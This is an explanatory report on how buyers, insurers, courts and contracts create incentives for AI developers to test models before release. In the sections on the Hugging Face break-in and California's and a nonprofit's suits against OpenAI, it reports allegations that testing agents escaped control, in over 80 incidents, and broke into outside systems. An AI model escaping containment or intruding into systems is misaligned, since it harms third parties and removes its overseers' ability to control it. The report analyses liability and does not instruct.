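Public buyers in Europe can attach a set of model clauses to contracts for high-risk AI systems. The clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery and, if the buyer asks, to repeat the tests in the buyer's environment. Repeating the tests would have been useful to the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model, because its performance varied widely between hospitals. But like the American rules, the clauses mainly concern whether a system works for its buyer.

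### Why one customer has little leverage

The average large company in a16z's survey expected to spend $11.6 million on language models in 2026. Anthropic takes in that much in about an hour and a half. A customer that threatened to leave unless Anthropic tested its next model for four more weeks would be asking the company to risk $260 million to keep at most $11.6 million.

A developer may refuse the terms a very large customer wants, even when that customer is the federal government. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute that reportedly began when the Pentagon insisted on using the company's model for "all lawful purposes". In this case, the government was asking for fewer restrictions, not more testing.

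Matching the $260 million would take 23 average companies, each moving its entire budget away from one developer for a year. If each company divides its spending equally among three developers, it would take 68 companies. Groups of that size exist in banking, insurance and health care. Competitors that jointly refuse to buy a product may break competition law, so it is safer for a trade association to publish standard terms that each member is free to use.

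Joint demands can also reduce the business a developer loses by delaying a release for testing. If most large buyers asked every developer for 20 days of outside testing, a rival that skipped the tests would have trouble winning business during the delay. Buyers would have to set a minimum they can verify, because if they asked only for "thorough testing", every developer could say it already complied.

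### How an insurer would price testing

An insurance premium covers the claims an insurer expects to pay, its running costs and a profit. If testing makes claims less likely, a tested product should be cheaper to insure. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover, and four more weeks of testing would reduce the chance of a disaster that leads to a claim for the full amount from 3% to 2%. The insurer's expected payments fall by $3 million, so it can offer a discount of about that much, which is little more than 1% of what the delay costs.

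The $300 million is realistic. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to that much cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure far lower. A discount big enough to pay for the delay would require about $26 billion of cover. An insurer can have more influence by refusing to cover an untested model, but only if customers or the law require developers to carry insurance.

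Insurance pricing works better for the businesses that use models. If 500 hours of testing can halve the claims assistant's owner's expected losses from severe errors, a modest premium discount may cover much of the cost of testing. The owner's insurer can also ask to see the results of the acceptance test.

To set the right discount, an insurer needs to know how much testing reduces losses. It would need records of about 3,800 releases with the extra testing and 3,800 without to distinguish a 2% chance of disaster from a 3% chance with the usual statistical confidence. If the leading developers together released 30 models a year, collecting those records would take more than 250 years. Insurers can instead use data on smaller, more frequent losses, such as those caused by chatbots that give customers wrong prices. But these data are of little help in estimating the chance of a disaster,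 and the models involved may be off the market by the time the insurer has analysed the records.

AI can also cause losses at many businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and rarely more than 120. But if all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of $10 billion in claims, and otherwise has none. Claims average $100 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $10 billion loss.

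### Exclusions, new policies and certificates

Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion was especially broad and applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions for now. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, also produced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026.

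A business that finds its insurance excludes its assistant's mistakes has more reason to test the assistant and question its supplier. But it also loses an insurer that might have demanded those tests, and many businesses won't notice the exclusion until they make a claim.

Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model first. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly in that assessment and later only 85%, the customer might have a claim. The assessment helps to set the price of the policy and provides the baseline for judging a claim. A careless test that overstated the chatbot's accuracy would cost the insurer money, so the insurer has a reason to test carefully.

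The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, combines insurance with a certificate called AIUC-1. To earn the certificate, an AI agent has to pass technical tests, and auditors check how the company that runs it manages security, reliability and other risks. This could save a small buyer much of the work of questioning a supplier. But the certificate is for a particular agent, so a customer service agent can deserve one even if its underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen.

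Whether a certificate deserves trust depends partly on who loses money if it is wrong. A certifier that earns only a fee for each certificate has a reason to pass weak products, unlike one that must also pay part of the resulting claims.

### When skipping tests is careless

American courts generally hold a company liable for negligence if its failure to take reasonable care harmed somebody. Lawyers still use a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. In the earlier example, four weeks of testing cost $260 million and saved the world $1 billion on average, so a developer that skipped those weeks was careless under Hand's rule.

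The victims might still lose, because they normally have to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the developer had taken care. Testing would have reduced the chance of disaster from 3% to 2%, so it would have prevented only one disaster in three. On these figures alone, every victim would fail to prove causation, and the careless developer would pay nothing. Evidence about the particular case can change this, such as a record showing that the developer dropped the test that would have revealed the fault.

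Strict liability avoids the problem because the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. A developer that expected to pay for the whole disaster would wait the four weeks. Courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for treating advanced AI the same way, since some of the risk it creates to digital infrastructure can't be removed. But courts usually reserve strict liability for dangers that remain even when people take reasonable care, so better testing would weaken the argument for applying it to AI.

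It is still unclear how courts will treat models that act without instructions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. In California, however, defendants have not been able to escape liability since January 2026 by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm".

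The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on that law in September when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of violating California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### California's suit against OpenAI

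On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their safeguards removed, in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were escaping, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The complaint blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

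The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, but according to the complaint, it was breaking its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

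OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. But California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information. Pointing to other developers may not help OpenAI much, because American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless, as in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios to receive storm warnings.

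The state makes two claims, neither of which depends on ordinary negligence. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI's descriptions of its testing were likely to deceive people, or whether its conduct was otherwise unlawful or unfair. The second is public nuisance, which requires interference with a right that many people share. The state can argue that the agents endangered any computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could answer that the known damage was limited, since Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models or data.

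If the state wins, the penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted a million Californians who had read misleading statements about safety. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but these would be hard to calculate for a research model that the company never meant to sell.

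A court order to change the testing may matter more than the money. Because the suit is about dangerous testing rather than too little testing, a badly designed order could discourage companies from running necessary tests on models with their safeguards removed. An order that set standards for containment and monitoring would avoid this. The dispute over the 80 incidents could also lead companies either to disclose every incident or to make fewer claims about their safety.

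Florida's June suit may reveal more about the duty of care. Its ten counts include negligence and strict liability, and it names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns harm from ChatGPT, which OpenAI did release, so the adequacy of testing before release is more likely to come up. Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot by November.

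### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

A developer can avoid some of this liability through its contracts. Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a customer to the fees it paid over the past year, and refuse to pay for lost profits. If the insurer pays $2 million a year for a model and a fault in the model causes $30 million of wrongly rejected claims, the insurer may recover only $2 million but still has to compensate its own customers. A large buyer can ask for a higher limit if the supplier skipped a promised test, so that skipping it could cost the supplier more.

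Public buyers also accept limits on contractors' liability. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, GSA's clause caps what the contractor owes for removing the system at 25% of the value of the affected order. For a $4 million order, the cap would be $1 million.

Such limits don't bind people who never signed the contract. A hospital attacked by criminals using the model can sue the developer for its full loss, but it first has to find out which model they used and show that better testing would have stopped them. If only one victim in ten can do this, the developer expects to pay for a tenth of the harm.

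### Disasters that no company can pay for

A developer can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would cause $500 billion of damage, the developer could pay at most $50 billion, and four more weeks of testing would reduce the chance of disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. The testing would reduce expected damage by $500 million, but the developer's expected liability by only $50 million. Even under strict liability with perfect evidence, the developer would lose $210 million by waiting. Insurance with a limit of $300 million would barely change this, and a customer's right to cancel its contract is worth little after a disaster of that size.

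The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of each large reactor buys private insurance, and all the operators contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than this insurance covers. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care how well its rivals test. But the nuclear law also limits the industry's total liability, so the public would still bear losses above that limit.

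Courts could also make companies pay more for small accidents that nearly became large ones. The Hugging Face break-in did limited known damage, so compensation for that damage alone would be far too small to reflect the risk. Punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, could make up some of the difference. But the US Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which is too little when the disaster the company narrowly avoided would have been thousands of times worse.
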